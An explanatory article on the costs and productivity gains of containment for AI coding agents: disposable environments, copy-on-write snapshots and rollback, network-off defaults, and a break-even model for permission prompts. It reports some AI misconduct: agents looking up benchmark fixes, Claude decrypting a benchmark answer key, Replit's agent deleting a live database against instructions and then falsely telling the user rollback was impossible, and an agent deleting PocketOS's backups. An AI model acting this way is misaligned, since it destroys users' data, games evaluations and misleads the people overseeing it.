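The best measurements of how environments affect agents come from coding benchmarks, which score agents on standard tasks. Anthropic defines the outcome of a benchmark run as the final state of the environment, so anything left over from an earlier run could change the score. Coding benchmarks therefore often run each task in a container, although leftovers inside the container can still distort the result. When Cursor hid the projects' version history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8 Max's score on the SWE-bench Pro benchmark fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, because the agent had often looked up the existing fix.

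Agents that start from the same image can still score differently if their machines differ in power. In an Anthropic experiment, *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, scores on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed by 6 percentage points between the machines with the least and most resources, more than the usual gap between the top models. Anthropic tried six configurations, according to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026). Allowing up to three times the specified resources mainly prevented spurious failures, with infrastructure errors falling from 5.8% to 2.1%. Beyond that, extra resources helped agents solve tasks they could not solve before.

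The same thing could easily happen in ordinary development. If a container has too little memory, the test runner may crash, and the developer may blame the agent or the code. A team that wants reproducible results needs to keep the container's resources constant as well as its contents.

Agents are unpredictable even on identical machines. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they chose. Scores still varied at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove randomness from a model's choice of words.

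These studies measure benchmark scores, not developers' time. The best indication of the time saved may be the former Stripe engineer's recollection that creating a new devbox solved most environment problems. He thinks regularly losing a day to a broken environment can outweigh almost any other benefit of good tools, so disposable environments could save substantial time where environments break often. A small project that installs in two minutes has much less to gain.

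### What disposable environments cost

Somebody has to build the images and keep them working. Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, notes that benchmark environments are hard to create and maintain. Because of infrastructure difficulties, OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems. Stripe's developer tools team grew to perhaps a dozen people by 2019, though devboxes were only part of their work and the company had over a thousand engineers to share the benefit.

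Smaller companies can rent much of the infrastructure. Three people at Ramp built the first version of Inspect in two weeks using Modal's machines, but the total effort has been much larger. Port's *Inside Ramp's software factory* reports that about five people are now responsible for Inspect and that more than 150 engineers have contributed to its code. Imprint also built the first version of fleet quickly, but took longer than expected to make it good enough for people to prefer it to their laptops.

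Warm machines cost money while they sit idle. Stripe has not published what its pool costs, so the following figures are invented. Suppose a company starts 20 tasks an hour and each machine takes 15 minutes to prepare. On average, five tasks will arrive in the time it takes to replace one machine, so the company might keep ten ready to cope with busy periods. At 50 cents an hour each, they cost $120 a day. If a developer's time costs $100 an hour, the pool pays for itself once it saves developers about five 15-minute waits a day.

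Those savings depend on someone waiting. Human engineers at Stripe waited for their devboxes, so a warm pool made sense for them. If an engineer starts a minion from a phone on the way to work, a 15-minute delay may not matter. A company that uses only unattended agents could save money with a smaller pool and slower starts, unless it needs results quickly.

Throwing the machine away also destroys useful work. The next agent may have to rebuild caches, reload test data and rediscover how to start the program. If the agent failed, the evidence of what went wrong may disappear too. These losses matter more for long tasks, because an agent may work for days and change its environment as it goes.

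Keeping some files off a disposable machine reduces what is lost when it is destroyed, but creates other work. In 2019 Stripe's engineers kept their source code on their laptops, partly so they could discard devboxes freely. A program copied each change to the devbox, and engineers sometimes ran a test before the copy had finished. They then saw the old code fail and looked for a bug they had already fixed. Stripe had to build a mechanism to make each test wait for the latest files. A team can also save the machine's state before destroying it, so that a later task can continue from where the agent stopped.

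## Snapshots and rollback

Most modern systems use a technique called copy-on-write to take a snapshot of a machine without copying its whole disk. Few teams would take snapshots often if each one required a full copy.

### Two copies of one disk

Suppose the agent fixing the failing test works on a disk with five blocks of data, labeled A to E. The system finds the blocks through a list. To take a snapshot, it copies only the list, so the snapshot and the live disk share all five blocks.

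The agent then edits a file in block C. The system writes the new version to an empty block, C2, and changes the live disk's list to A, B, C2, D, E. It leaves C unchanged because the snapshot still uses it. The snapshot and the live disk together take up six blocks, while two full copies would take up ten.

If the edit was a mistake, the system can undo it by going back to the old list, which is called rollback. If the developer wants a second agent to try a different fix from the same starting point, the system gives that agent another copy of the old list, which is called branching. Rollback is mainly useful for safety and branching for productivity, but both start again from an old list and differ only in whether the developer keeps the first attempt.

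*Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) proposes building branching into the operating system. Several attempts start from the same frozen set of files, and each attempt's changes stay private. The files from the first attempt to succeed replace the originals, and the system discards the other attempts.

Snapshots make some of the damage an agent does reversible without restricting what it can reach, but only if the agent cannot delete the snapshots too. The agent that wiped PocketOS's database also deleted the backups.

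### Files, running programs and databases

Undoing an agent's work can involve three kinds of state:

- Files are the easiest to restore. Git can bring back earlier versions of a project's code, and file systems such as Apple's APFS can bring back a whole disk.
- Running programs keep data in memory, which a copy of the disk does not include. A Linux tool called CRIU can save a program's memory and open files and rebuild the program later. A virtual-machine snapshot can cover everything at once. According to AWS's *Working with snapshots*, the snapshots behind its small virtual machines include the disk and the memory of every running process.
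- Databases often run on another company's servers, so a snapshot of the agent's machine misses them. Some database services, such as Neon, offer copy-on-write branches of their own.

Restoring only the files can leave running programs in a state that no longer matches them. Suppose the agent changes a configuration file, starts the program with the new settings and then abandons the idea. Git restores the old file, but the program is still using the settings it read at startup. The next test runs against old files and new settings, and may fail for a reason that isn't in the code. Restoring only the program leaves its memory referring to files that have since changed.

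Existing agents often roll back a project's files but not its running programs. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) note in *DeltaBox* that the coding agents SWE-agent and OpenHands have this limitation because they reset projects with Git. One remedy is to restart everything and repeat the agent's earlier commands. When the researchers tried this, restoring a state took 14.2 seconds on average, and copying the files accounted for only 4% of that time.

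### How DeltaBox restores both together

DeltaBox is a sandbox that saves files and running programs as a pair. Its design relies on the fact that an agent changes little at each step. In the researchers' recordings, an average step changed about 12% of the program's memory and 0.005% of the files. DeltaBox works as follows:

1. When the agent finishes an action, DeltaBox freezes the layer of the file system that contains the latest changes and puts an empty layer on top. Later edits go into the new layer.
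2. It also makes a copy-on-write duplicate of the running program and pauses it. In the background, it writes the program's state to disk in case it later needs to free the memory that the duplicate occupies.
3. To roll back, it switches to the old layers and starts a new copy of the paused program. The program receives no commands until both are ready.

Saving a state takes about 11 milliseconds and happens while the agent is waiting for the language model anyway. Dong and colleagues measured the last three methods below and give typical ranges for the first two.

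| Method | Restores files | Restores running programs | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git worktree | Yes | No | 100 ms to 1 s | 100 ms to 1 s |
| File-system snapshot (Btrfs or LVM) | Yes | No | 10 to 100 ms | 10 ms to 1 s |
| Virtual machine (CubeSandbox) | Yes | Yes | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| Virtual machine (E2B) | Yes | Yes | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| DeltaBox | Yes | Yes | 11 ms | 1.9 ms |

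File-system snapshots can be quick, but they don't save running programs. Virtual-machine snapshots do, but the machine has to pause during the snapshot. More than half of the delay after a restore comes from waiting for the agent inside the machine to respond again.

These differences matter most when an agent rolls back often. The researchers tested tree search, in which an agent tries several actions from one state, scores the results and returns to the most promising state. Each problem involved about 26 saves and 28 restores. At E2B's speeds, that adds roughly 40 seconds per problem. E2B made the runs 64% to 86% longer than the model and the commands alone would have taken, while DeltaBox added 1% to 2%. A developer who rolls back twice a day would save less than a second on the restores.

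Companies that train agents may have more to gain. Reinforcement learning trains a model on the results of its own attempts. This often requires starting many copies of one environment at every step, and expensive processors may sit idle until the copies are ready. For batches of 16 and 64 copies, Dong and colleagues calculated that the processors would be busy 95% to 97% of the time with DeltaBox, 66% to 67% with E2B and 47% to 57% with CubeSandbox.

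Some of DeltaBox's speed comes from weaker separation between branches. E2B and CubeSandbox usually give every branch its own virtual machine, while DeltaBox runs all the branches of a task in one, where they share a kernel and any files outside the project folder. DeltaBox does not save or restore those files, so one branch's changes to them could affect the other branches and survive a rollback.

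DeltaBox also needs its own addition to the Linux kernel. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) describes a way to copy a whole running container without kernel changes or special privileges, so more developers could use it on machines they do not control.

### Storage and delay

A copy-on-write snapshot takes up almost no space at first. The Eclectic Light Company's *APFS* (2024) explains that the snapshot grows as the live disk changes, because the system has to keep every old block the snapshot still uses. Once everything on the live disk has changed, the snapshot effectively takes up as much space as a full copy. If an agent changes 1 GB of a 50 GB disk each day, a week of daily snapshots needs about 7 GB, compared with 350 GB for seven full copies. An agent that rewrites most of the disk every day would lose nearly all of that saving.

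Saving running programs also uses memory. With no limit on the number of paused programs, DeltaBox's memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 snapshots. DeltaBox can skip snapshots after steps that only read files, which made up 77% of the steps in one test. This saves memory but takes some extra time, because DeltaBox has to repeat those steps after a restore.

Slow restores can also cancel out the benefit. At the cloud company Vercel, a quarter of snapshot restores originally took more than 40 seconds. Its engineers got three quarters of restores to finish in under one second by running parts of the work in parallel and keeping copies of the data nearby. Most developers will have to rely on a provider for this kind of engineering.

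Frequent snapshots slow an agent's work much less when the system saves only what changed. In *Planarian*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) took a snapshot after every command or other tool call by an agent. Saving only the changes added 1% to the completion time of system administration tasks and less than 3% to that of build and configuration tasks. Full snapshots added 20% and 59%, respectively.

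With 3% overhead, an hour-long task takes just under two minutes longer, so the snapshots would break even if one task in ten otherwise needed 18 minutes of repairs. With 59% overhead, the same task takes 35 minutes longer, and one task in ten would have to need almost six hours of repairs. Efficient snapshots could therefore save more time than they add by undoing ordinary mistakes, such as a failed upgrade that leaves packages half-installed, while full snapshots after every command probably could not.

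Developers who already use Git gain less from snapshots, since Git can undo most changes to code with almost no extra effort. Snapshots can also restore what Git usually leaves out, such as installed packages, test data and running programs.

### Whether branching improves results

In *SWE-Replay*, Ding and Zhang (2026) tested whether agents do better if they resume from the middle of an earlier attempt. People often improve an agent's results by having it attempt a problem several times and choosing the best answer. Each attempt usually starts from scratch, so they pay for the model to read the same files and work out the same things again.

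SWE-Replay makes the first of ten attempts from scratch. Each of the other nine has an even chance of starting from scratch or branching from an earlier attempt. When branching, it excludes attempts that broke existing tests and favours points where the agent had read an unusual combination of files and was reasoning at length. The agent then takes a different step from the chosen point and continues.

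On SWE-Bench Verified, the method reduced costs by up to 17.4% and improved performance by up to 3.8%, but these two figures come from different models. With Gemini 3 Pro, the cost per problem fell from $2.88 to $2.38, but the share of problems solved rose only from 75.4% to 75.6%, which is one more problem out of 500. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, costs fell by 13.2% and the share solved rose from 58.0% to 60.2%, a relative improvement of 3.8% but only 2.2 percentage points.

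The savings look more reliable than the improvement in performance. On SWE-Bench Verified, costs fell by 11% to 17% in all five combinations of model and agent software. The performance improvements there were no larger than the differences Bjarnason and colleagues found between identical single runs, although choosing the best of ten attempts may make the results vary less. On two other benchmarks, performance rose from 28.7% to 29.0% and from 31.0% to 38.0%, while costs fell by 3.1% and 9.0%.

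SWE-Replay is only partial evidence for snapshots, because it does not save the full state of the machine. Ding and Zhang rejected full snapshots because they take up too much storage. If an agent has changed only the project's files, SWE-Replay records the differences at each step and reapplies them later, which takes seconds. If the agent has changed anything else, for example by installing a package, SWE-Replay repeats all the earlier actions.

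The money saved therefore comes from branching, and simple records of file changes were often enough to make branching possible. Full snapshots would help most where SWE-Replay has to repeat actions, especially long builds or test runs. They would also help if the result depended on a running program. The savings are measured against ten separate attempts, so a developer who asks for one fix and accepts it would save nothing.

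Gains can be much larger when failure sends an agent back to the beginning. Guo and colleagues let an agent return to saved states in three video games. Within 100 steps, it scored 15 times as high in Mario as an agent that could not go back, and 1.4 times as high in Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft. The agent kept its record of what had gone wrong, so it could try something different. Snapshots also changed the games' timing, which accounted for part of the improvement. A coding agent usually loses less from a mistake than a player who has to restart the level, so the gain in Mario is a poor guide to what developers should expect.

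Somebody also has to choose the right state to return to. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) points out that a technically perfect snapshot can contain a document that failed its checks or an outdated plan. If an agent introduced a bug an hour before anyone noticed, the latest snapshot will probably contain the bug too.

### The deletion at Replit

Replit, a platform where people build apps by instructing an agent, had snapshots before its best-known accident. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was using the agent to build an app. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, even though Lemkin had told it not to change anything.

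The agent could do this because the app used one database for both development and live data, which Lemkin had not realised. According to SaaStr's account, the agent then claimed rollback was impossible. The agent was wrong, and Lemkin recovered the data.

Replit had launched a history feature about two months earlier. Each checkpoint covered both the code and the database, according to *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025), a post for the database company Neon. Neon kept the history of the data, typically for up to seven days, and could create a copy-on-write branch from any moment in that period. A user could preview an old version of the app before deciding to restore it.

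The snapshots were available, but the agent that caused the damage gave the user false information about them. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups and rollback, and that its claim nearly prevented the recovery. A restore button is much less useful if the user believes an agent's false claims about it.

The Stack quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, as saying the company had backups and a one-click restore for the whole project. Masad also announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that the company released this separation in beta after the backlash. Replit also promised better rollback, a mode that lets the agent plan but not change anything, and a way for the agent to access the documentation.

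The separation is a stronger safeguard than the snapshots because it prevents the deletion. Replit's current documentation says the agent cannot modify the live database. It can usually inspect the live data through a read-only copy, so it can still investigate problems. When the user publishes the app, changes to the structure of the development database reach the live one, and the app sometimes goes offline briefly.

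Users still have to restore some things separately. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a rollback leaves the development database unchanged unless the user chooses to include it. Replit's *Production Databases* describes a different tool that returns live data to an earlier moment but does not restore the app's code. Using only one of these tools can leave old code running with new data. But restoring live data automatically would also be risky, because returning a shop's database to its noon state would erase every order placed that afternoon.

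Replit originally built its snapshot technology to make collaboration and experimentation easier for developers, according to a summary of Brewster and Chávez's *Inside Replit's Snapshot Engine*. Its file system could copy a project almost instantly, which later let agents experiment and undo their changes. As with Stripe's devboxes, a tool built for convenience made a safety measure easier to add. The original purpose suggests that Replit expected snapshots to be worth their cost even without agents, though the company has not published a comparison of the costs and the time saved.

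### Emails, payments and leaked data

A rollback restores only the systems it covers. If an agent emails a customer, pays a supplier and then deletes the wrong file, restoring its machine brings back the file but doesn't recall the email or the payment.

Restoring the agent can make matters worse, because it also erases the agent's record of the payment. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why the usual protection against double payments can fail in this case. A bank recognises a repeated request by its reference number, but a restored agent may generate a new number, so the bank treats the request as a second payment. Zheng and colleagues found reports of repeated actions or similar problems in all 12 agent frameworks they examined.

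Software can reverse some changes outside the agent's machine if it prepares in advance. Guo and colleagues built a system that sends an agent's database requests through a proxy, which saves the old values before changing or deleting anything. During a rollback, the proxy restores those values in reverse order. It rejects requests it cannot undo. In a test with 50 database tasks, restoring the database and the agent's machine together added 3% to the completion time.

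This approach is harder to combine with branching, because two branches on one machine can have separate files but would both change the same outside database. Guo and colleagues therefore block a new branch from using the proxy unless the database can branch too. The approach also assumes that nobody else is changing the same data, which is often untrue of a live database.

For many other actions, the best remedy is a second action, such as a refund or an apology. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any form of rollback. Even a perfect rollback system could not undo a leak, because restoring the agent's machine does not delete a customer list or password already sent to an outside server. The owner can replace the password, but not the customers' addresses.

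## Network access off by default

Turning network access off by default can prevent leaks that a rollback can't undo. It may also save time, even though developers constantly download packages, read documentation and call outside services. Some teams cut their builds off from the internet long before they had AI agents, because it made the results more dependable.

### What happens to a blocked connection

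Suppose the agent fixing the failing test finds that the project needs a date library and runs "npm install" to download it. The simplest kind of sandbox gives the command no network access, so the download fails.

A proxy allows finer control. Anthropic describes how Claude Code's sandbox handles a connection:

1. The operating system leaves the command no direct route to the internet. On Linux, the command runs in a separate network space with no connection to the real one. On macOS, Seatbelt blocks connections other than the one to the proxy.
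2. Claude Code sets variables that tell programs to send their requests through the proxy.
3. The installer asks the proxy to connect to registry.npmjs.org, which hosts the packages. The proxy checks this name against the allowed and denied domains.
4. If the name is on the allowlist, the proxy looks up its address. It refuses the connection if the name leads only to the developer's own machine or other local addresses.
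5. If the name is on neither list, the command normally waits for the user to decide.

Auto mode replaces the last step. Claude names the hosts a command needs, the classifier reviews them together with the command, and an approval opens those hosts for that command only.

Filtering by domain gives only coarse control over what an agent can do. Claude Code's proxy does not normally read encrypted traffic, and Cursor's *sandbox.json reference* says that Cursor matches only domains and IP addresses, ignoring the rest of a URL. The cloud version of Codex can also limit the agent to the types of request that programs normally use to read data, according to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*. Even then, data can still leak through an allowed destination.

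Turning network access off also doesn't necessarily block all web content. Claude Code's built-in web search and page-fetching tools run outside its sandbox and follow separate permission rules. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex's web search by default uses an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. An agent may therefore be able to read about the date library but not install it.

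### Defaults in current tools

The main coding tools differ both in whether the block is on from the start and in what it lets through.

| Tool | On without set-up? | What commands can reach at first | Other destinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, local | Yes | Nothing | Codex asks for approval |
| Codex, cloud | Yes | Everything during setup, then nothing | Blocked until the user changes the environment's settings |
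| Claude Code, local | No | Nothing, once the user turns the sandbox on | The user decides, or the classifier in auto mode |
| Claude Code, web | Yes | Package registries, code hosts and other listed sites | Blocked until someone adds them |
| Cursor, local | Yes, for commands that run in the sandbox | Common package and language sites | A classifier reviews the command in the recommended mode |
| Zed | Yes | Nothing | Zed asks for approval |

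Zed turned its sandbox on for all users with release 1.14. Its network controls are coarser on Windows, where it can only allow all network access or none because it cannot limit commands to particular hosts.

When Cursor introduced its sandbox in version 2.0, commands inside it had no network access. Cursor's *Run Modes* now describes a looser default that adds a long built-in list of allowed destinations, including GitHub, Google and Docker. Anthropic takes a similar approach for Claude Code on the web, and GitHub gives its Copilot cloud agent a firewall with a recommended allowlist for downloading dependencies. These companies seem to have concluded that most users would not accept an agent that cannot install packages.

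In Codex's cloud version, a setup script installs the project's packages with full internet access, and the agent then works offline. OpenAI also removes any passwords and keys configured for the environment before the agent starts. Since the agent already has the packages it is likely to need, working offline hinders it little unless it needs something new.

### Builds that can read only declared inputs

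The best-established productivity benefit comes from hermetic builds, which can read only declared inputs. Without this restriction, a build script might download the newest version of a date library each time it runs. If the library's developers release a new version on Tuesday, the same source code can produce a different program on Wednesday than it did on Monday. The cause can be hard to find because nobody on the team has changed anything.

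With the network off, the download fails the first time anyone tries it. The team then has to declare the library as an input, usually with an exact version and a checksum, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. If someone alters the file, the checksum no longer matches.

Declared inputs also make it safe to reuse old results. Before each step, the build tool computes a hash of everything the step may read, such as the source files, the compiler and the libraries. If the hash matches one from an earlier run, the tool fetches the stored output and skips the step. This is correct only if the step depends on nothing else. An undeclared download does not affect the hash, so the tool could return outdated output after the downloaded file changes.

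Caching can save a lot of time on large projects. In *Does Using Bazel Help Speed Up Continuous Integration Builds?* (2024), Zheng, Adams and Hassan used Bazel, a Google build tool designed around declared inputs, to rebuild the last 100 commits of 70 open-source projects with and without cached results. Among projects with long builds, caching made the median build 4.2 to 4.7 times as fast, depending on the type of cache. At that rate, a 40-minute build would take about nine minutes.

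The network block is only partly responsible for the speedup. The study compared cached builds with builds from scratch, and Bazel can cache results without a network block. The block makes the cache more trustworthy by catching one kind of undeclared input. A team that turns off the network but never sets up a cache gets none of this speedup, and a project that builds in 20 seconds has little to gain from caching.

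Evidence on reproducibility comes from Nix, a package manager that normally builds software in a sandbox without internet access. It makes an exception for downloads whose checksum the package's author has recorded in advance. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann rebuilt 709,816 packages from versions of the Nix collection dating from 2017 to 2023 (*Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, 2025). More than 99% still built successfully. Between 69% and 91% were bit-for-bit identical to the originals, depending on the version of the collection, and the share tended to be higher for later versions.

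Anyone who has to repair old software benefits if it still builds years later. But the study did not build the same packages with open network access for comparison, so it does not show how much the block contributed. Blocking the network is also not enough to make results identical. About 15% of the mismatches arose because the build had written the current date into its output, which does not require network access.

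### Tests that depend on someone else's server

A test that contacts an outside service can fail because the service is down, slow or limiting requests. A person might recognise the cause and wait, but an agent told to make the test pass could easily spend an hour changing code that was working, and might introduce a bug.

Flaky tests take up developers' time even without agents. *Cost of Flaky Tests in Continuous Integration* (Leinen, Elsner and colleagues, 2024) found that dealing with them took at least 2.5% of developers' productive time on one large industrial project, or at least four hours a month for someone who works 160.

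Network problems account for some of this time, though the study does not separate them out. *Systemic Flakiness* (2025), by Parry, Kapfhammer and colleagues, suggests that their share can be substantial. It examined 810 flaky tests from 24 Java projects, using records of 10,000 runs of their test suites. Three quarters of the tests belonged to groups that tended to fail together, and these groups averaged 13.5 tests. The researchers read the error reports and found that the main causes of these shared failures were intermittent network problems and unstable outside dependencies.

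Blocking the network makes a test that relies on an outside service fail every time, even if it used to fail only once in fifty runs. The test becomes reliable once somebody replaces the service with a stand-in, such as a small program that returns a saved response. Writing the stand-in might take an afternoon. If the flaky test had been taking up an hour of the team's time each month, the stand-in would save more time than it took to write within half a year.

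If the real service changes its response format, a test that uses a stand-in will keep passing while the program fails for customers. Teams therefore still need a few tests that contact the real service, preferably run separately so they don't interrupt an agent's unrelated work.

### Evaluations with the answers online

Network access can also spoil a test of the agent. Many benchmarks take their problems from public projects or publish their questions online, so an agent that can search the web may find the answer instead of working it out.

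*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) tested search agents on three question-and-answer benchmarks. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found copies of the benchmark, with answers, on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. With Hugging Face blocked, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. Other websites could hold the answers too, so blocking one known source is a weaker remedy than starting from an empty allowlist.

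An effect on 3% of questions barely changes an overall score, but scores on coding benchmarks can change much more. In Cursor's SWE-bench Pro experiment, the score fell by about 14 percentage points. Cursor also hid the projects' version history, so it is unclear how much of the drop was due to the internet. Cutting the connection alone would have left that history on the agent's disk. Anthropic has seen Claude search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. In another case, Claude worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key.

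Running evaluations offline saves work by producing results that people can use. A company that picks a model because of an inflated score may use the wrong one for months, and a researcher who discovers that answers leaked in from the web has to run everything again. Offline tests are also easier to repeat, since the web changes between runs.

In October 2026, Anthropic went further and, for safety reasons, suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* describes unintended actions Claude had taken on real websites, including sites run by US government agencies. Because the reason was safety, the decision is not evidence that the productivity gains from going offline outweigh the losses, although it should also make answers harder to look up.

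Turning network access off by default also makes some evaluations harder to run. An evaluation of how well an agent researches questions on the web, for example, needs either the web or a closed copy of the relevant sites. Somebody has to collect the pages for that copy and keep it realistic, and evaluators may still miss problems that only appear on live websites.

### Failed installs and missing connections

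With network access off, the most common problem in everyday development is probably a failed installation. If the agent needs a package that nobody installed in advance, it has to stop, ask for access or write its own replacement. Writing a replacement can create the most work, because the team then has to maintain code that a standard library would have provided.

Installing everything beforehand only helps if the installation works. In *Codex cloud*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user could not get a small formatting problem fixed because the setup script had failed to download the project's packages. The user estimated that this happened about 30% of the time, though retrying usually worked. The network was on during setup, so the block did not cause the failure, but an agent that starts work offline cannot download the missing packages itself.

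Anthropic reduces the number of downloads by saving the result of a successful setup script. If the script finishes within about five minutes, later Claude Code sessions on the web start from a stored copy of the disk, which normally lasts about a week. If the script takes longer, every new session has to run it again. Large projects would benefit most from the cache, but they are also the most likely to exceed the time limit.

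Even an allowed connection can fail, because the proxy only works for programs that send their requests through it, and most database drivers do not. In *Codex internet access not working*, another OpenAI forum thread, a user's tests could not reach the trading service they called. The only error was that the network was unreachable, which is little help to someone who has just turned network access on. A second user replied that the program's web requests had to use the proxy setting, and suggested adding this to the documentation.

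Claude Code's sandbox has several gaps of this kind. On a Mac, downloading code over SSH, a common way to log in to code hosts, fails even if the host is on the allowlist. On Linux, a sandboxed command cannot connect directly to a database running outside the sandbox on the developer's own machine. In both cases, the developer may have to let some commands run with full access. Each exception takes time to set up and removes part of the protection.

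*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes how restrictions on Codex frustrated some users into choosing Full Access mode, which has no sandbox. The blocked actions were often mundane network calls or simple scripts. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 needed to leave the sandbox, and an automatic reviewer approved 713 of those. If the reviewer was usually right, nearly all the actions the sandbox restricted were legitimate.

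The same reviewer makes a network-off default much less disruptive. After four of the seven actions it refused, the agent found a safer method, and after only three did it ask the user a question. The sample includes blocked file access as well as connections, and Trębacz and colleagues note that the proportions depend on how people use and configure the tool. Still, a developer who would have turned off a strict block because of constant questions might well keep one that results in three questions per 10,000 actions.

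### Keeping an allowlist up to date

Writing an allowlist can be difficult because installing one package may require access to several domains. The package's description can come from one domain and its file from another, and the package may then download another component from a third. OpenAI warns that finding the right domains may take "some trial and error" and offers a preset list of common ones.

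How much upkeep the list needs depends on the project. In *Cursor 2.5*, a thread on Cursor's forum about its network controls, one user says most of their projects need only the npm package registry and a couple of other services. That list might take ten minutes to write and rarely need changes. Another user, setting up Cursor for a company, asks whether administrators have to paste in Cursor's default domains themselves. An administrator's allowlist replaces those set by users and projects, so a missing entry can block a whole team.

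An allowlist does not always prevent interruptions, either. In *Auto-Run network access `sandbox.json + Defaults` seems to not be working*, a user who had chosen a network policy reports that Cursor still asked for approval to contact domains on its default list. Cursor's staff reproduced the problem. The model had no information about which domains were on the list, so it requested general network access, and Cursor treated this as a request for more than the settings allowed.

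Tool makers' advice can also lead users away from containment. When another user's build failed because it could not load Google's web fonts, Cursor's staff suggested in *Sandbox Network access* that the user switch to approving commands individually. Cursor's current default list includes the domain that serves the font files, so fewer people should have this problem now, but other projects will need domains that are not on the list.

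### Where the block pays

Turning network access off by default is most likely to raise productivity when the work has a fixed set of inputs. A build whose libraries rarely change needs the internet only when somebody updates them. The team declares each library once and benefits every time it reuses a stored result. Tests are also a good candidate if they run often and the team has already written stand-ins for outside services. Without those stand-ins, the change may well take more time than it saves in the first month.

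The case for turning off network access by default is clearest for evaluations, because a result is close to worthless if the agent looked up the answers. The exceptions are evaluations of web research and other skills that need live information.

Turning network access off by default is usually a poor fit for exploratory work. A developer who asks an agent to compare five charting libraries wants it to install all five, read their current documentation and try their examples. Each library may need new entries on the allowlist, and the developer will probably discard four of them the same day. The work has no repeated build to speed up or stable result to reproduce. A cached web search helps with the reading, but it may miss a release from the same week.

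The comparisons of agents with and without internet access are a poor guide to this kind of work, because looking things up counts as cheating in them. Cursor restricted access so that its agent could not copy an existing fix. On a real project, finding an existing fix is often the best outcome, and an agent without access would have to spend time and money solving the problem again.

Many projects involve both kinds of work, and a developer can use a different setting for each. The agent could have broad network access while it looks for a suitable date library, in an environment without passwords or private data. Once the developer has picked a library and recorded its version and checksum, the agent can finish the fix and run the tests offline.

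## When the gains exceed the costs

Whether containment pays for itself depends on four quantities, all measured in hours over the same period:

- G is the productivity gain: the adopter's time saved, plus the value of any extra output.
- C is the cost: set-up, upkeep and the time lost when containment blocks something legitimate.
- R is the reduction in what the adopter expects to lose through accidents and attacks.
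- E is the reduction in the harm that other people can expect.

Containment pays for itself if G is at least as large as C. It is privately worthwhile if G + R is at least as large as C. If G + R is less than C, only E can justify containment, and the person paying for it has little reason to adopt it voluntarily.

G takes the developer's current habits as given. Developers lose time to permission prompts, necessary or not, so removing the prompts counts as a productivity gain even though they exist only because people worry about accidents.

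### A day with 60 prompts

Suppose a developer answers 60 permission prompts a day and spends 20 seconds on each. If a sandbox removes 84% of them, the reduction Anthropic reported for Claude Code, it saves 16.8 minutes a day. If setup takes four hours, that averages 4 minutes a day over 60 working days, leaving a net saving of 12.8 minutes a day.

Now suppose the developer loses 5 minutes whenever the sandbox blocks a legitimate operation and somebody has to work out why. The sandbox breaks even at about 2.6 blocked operations a day, and pays for itself if there are fewer. The general formula is:

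break-even blocked operations per day = (n × r × t − S ÷ D) ÷ k

Here n is the number of prompts a day, r the share of them the sandbox removes, t the time per prompt, S the set-up time, D the number of days the developer uses the sandbox and k the time lost per blocked operation. The ten or so prompts that remain each day don't appear in the formula, because the developer would have to answer them with or without the sandbox.

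All of these numbers except the 84% are assumptions. Sixty prompts is plausible, since Anthropic says developers face prompts for "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day. The 20 seconds is harder to check because Salerno and colleagues found no earlier study of how developers decide on individual requests from coding agents. The 84% comes from internal testing, according to *Claude Code Sandboxing*, a summary of Anthropic's announcement, so other companies may see a different reduction.

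Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter:

| Change to the example | Daily saving before any blocked operations | Break-even blocked operations per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 minutes | 2.6 |
| No set-up time | 16.8 minutes | 3.4 |
| The sandbox removes 40% of prompts | 4 minutes | 0.8 |
| Each prompt takes 2 seconds | −2.3 minutes | None |
| Each blocked operation costs 1 minute | 12.8 minutes | 12.8 |
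| One in 20 of the removed prompts would have cost another 10 minutes of concentration | 38 minutes | 7.6 |

Set-up time matters least, and the four-hour figure may be too high for a simple project. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox needs only two extra packages on Linux. Zed turns its sandbox on by default. Most of the four hours would be spent finding out which files and servers the project needs.

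The time lost to each blocked operation matters much more. A clear error message that names the blocked server could cut the time needed to find and fix the problem from five minutes to one. The sandbox could then block five times as many operations before the time lost exceeded the time saved. Tool makers can probably save users more time by improving these messages than by removing the last few prompts.

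The last row of the table tests the effect of lost concentration. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research finding that recovery from an on-screen interruption takes 10 to 15 minutes for bug fixes and 30 to 60 minutes for architecture and security tasks. Not every permission prompt can take this long to recover from, because 50 ten-minute recoveries would take more than eight hours. But if even a few prompts a day interrupt demanding work, the developer loses more time recovering from them than clicking through all the prompts.

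### Three baselines

The example assumes that the developer would otherwise read and answer every prompt. Many don't. In figures that Anthropic published in August 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts bypassed. Many other users now have automatic approval by default. The same sandbox gives very different results for these three groups:

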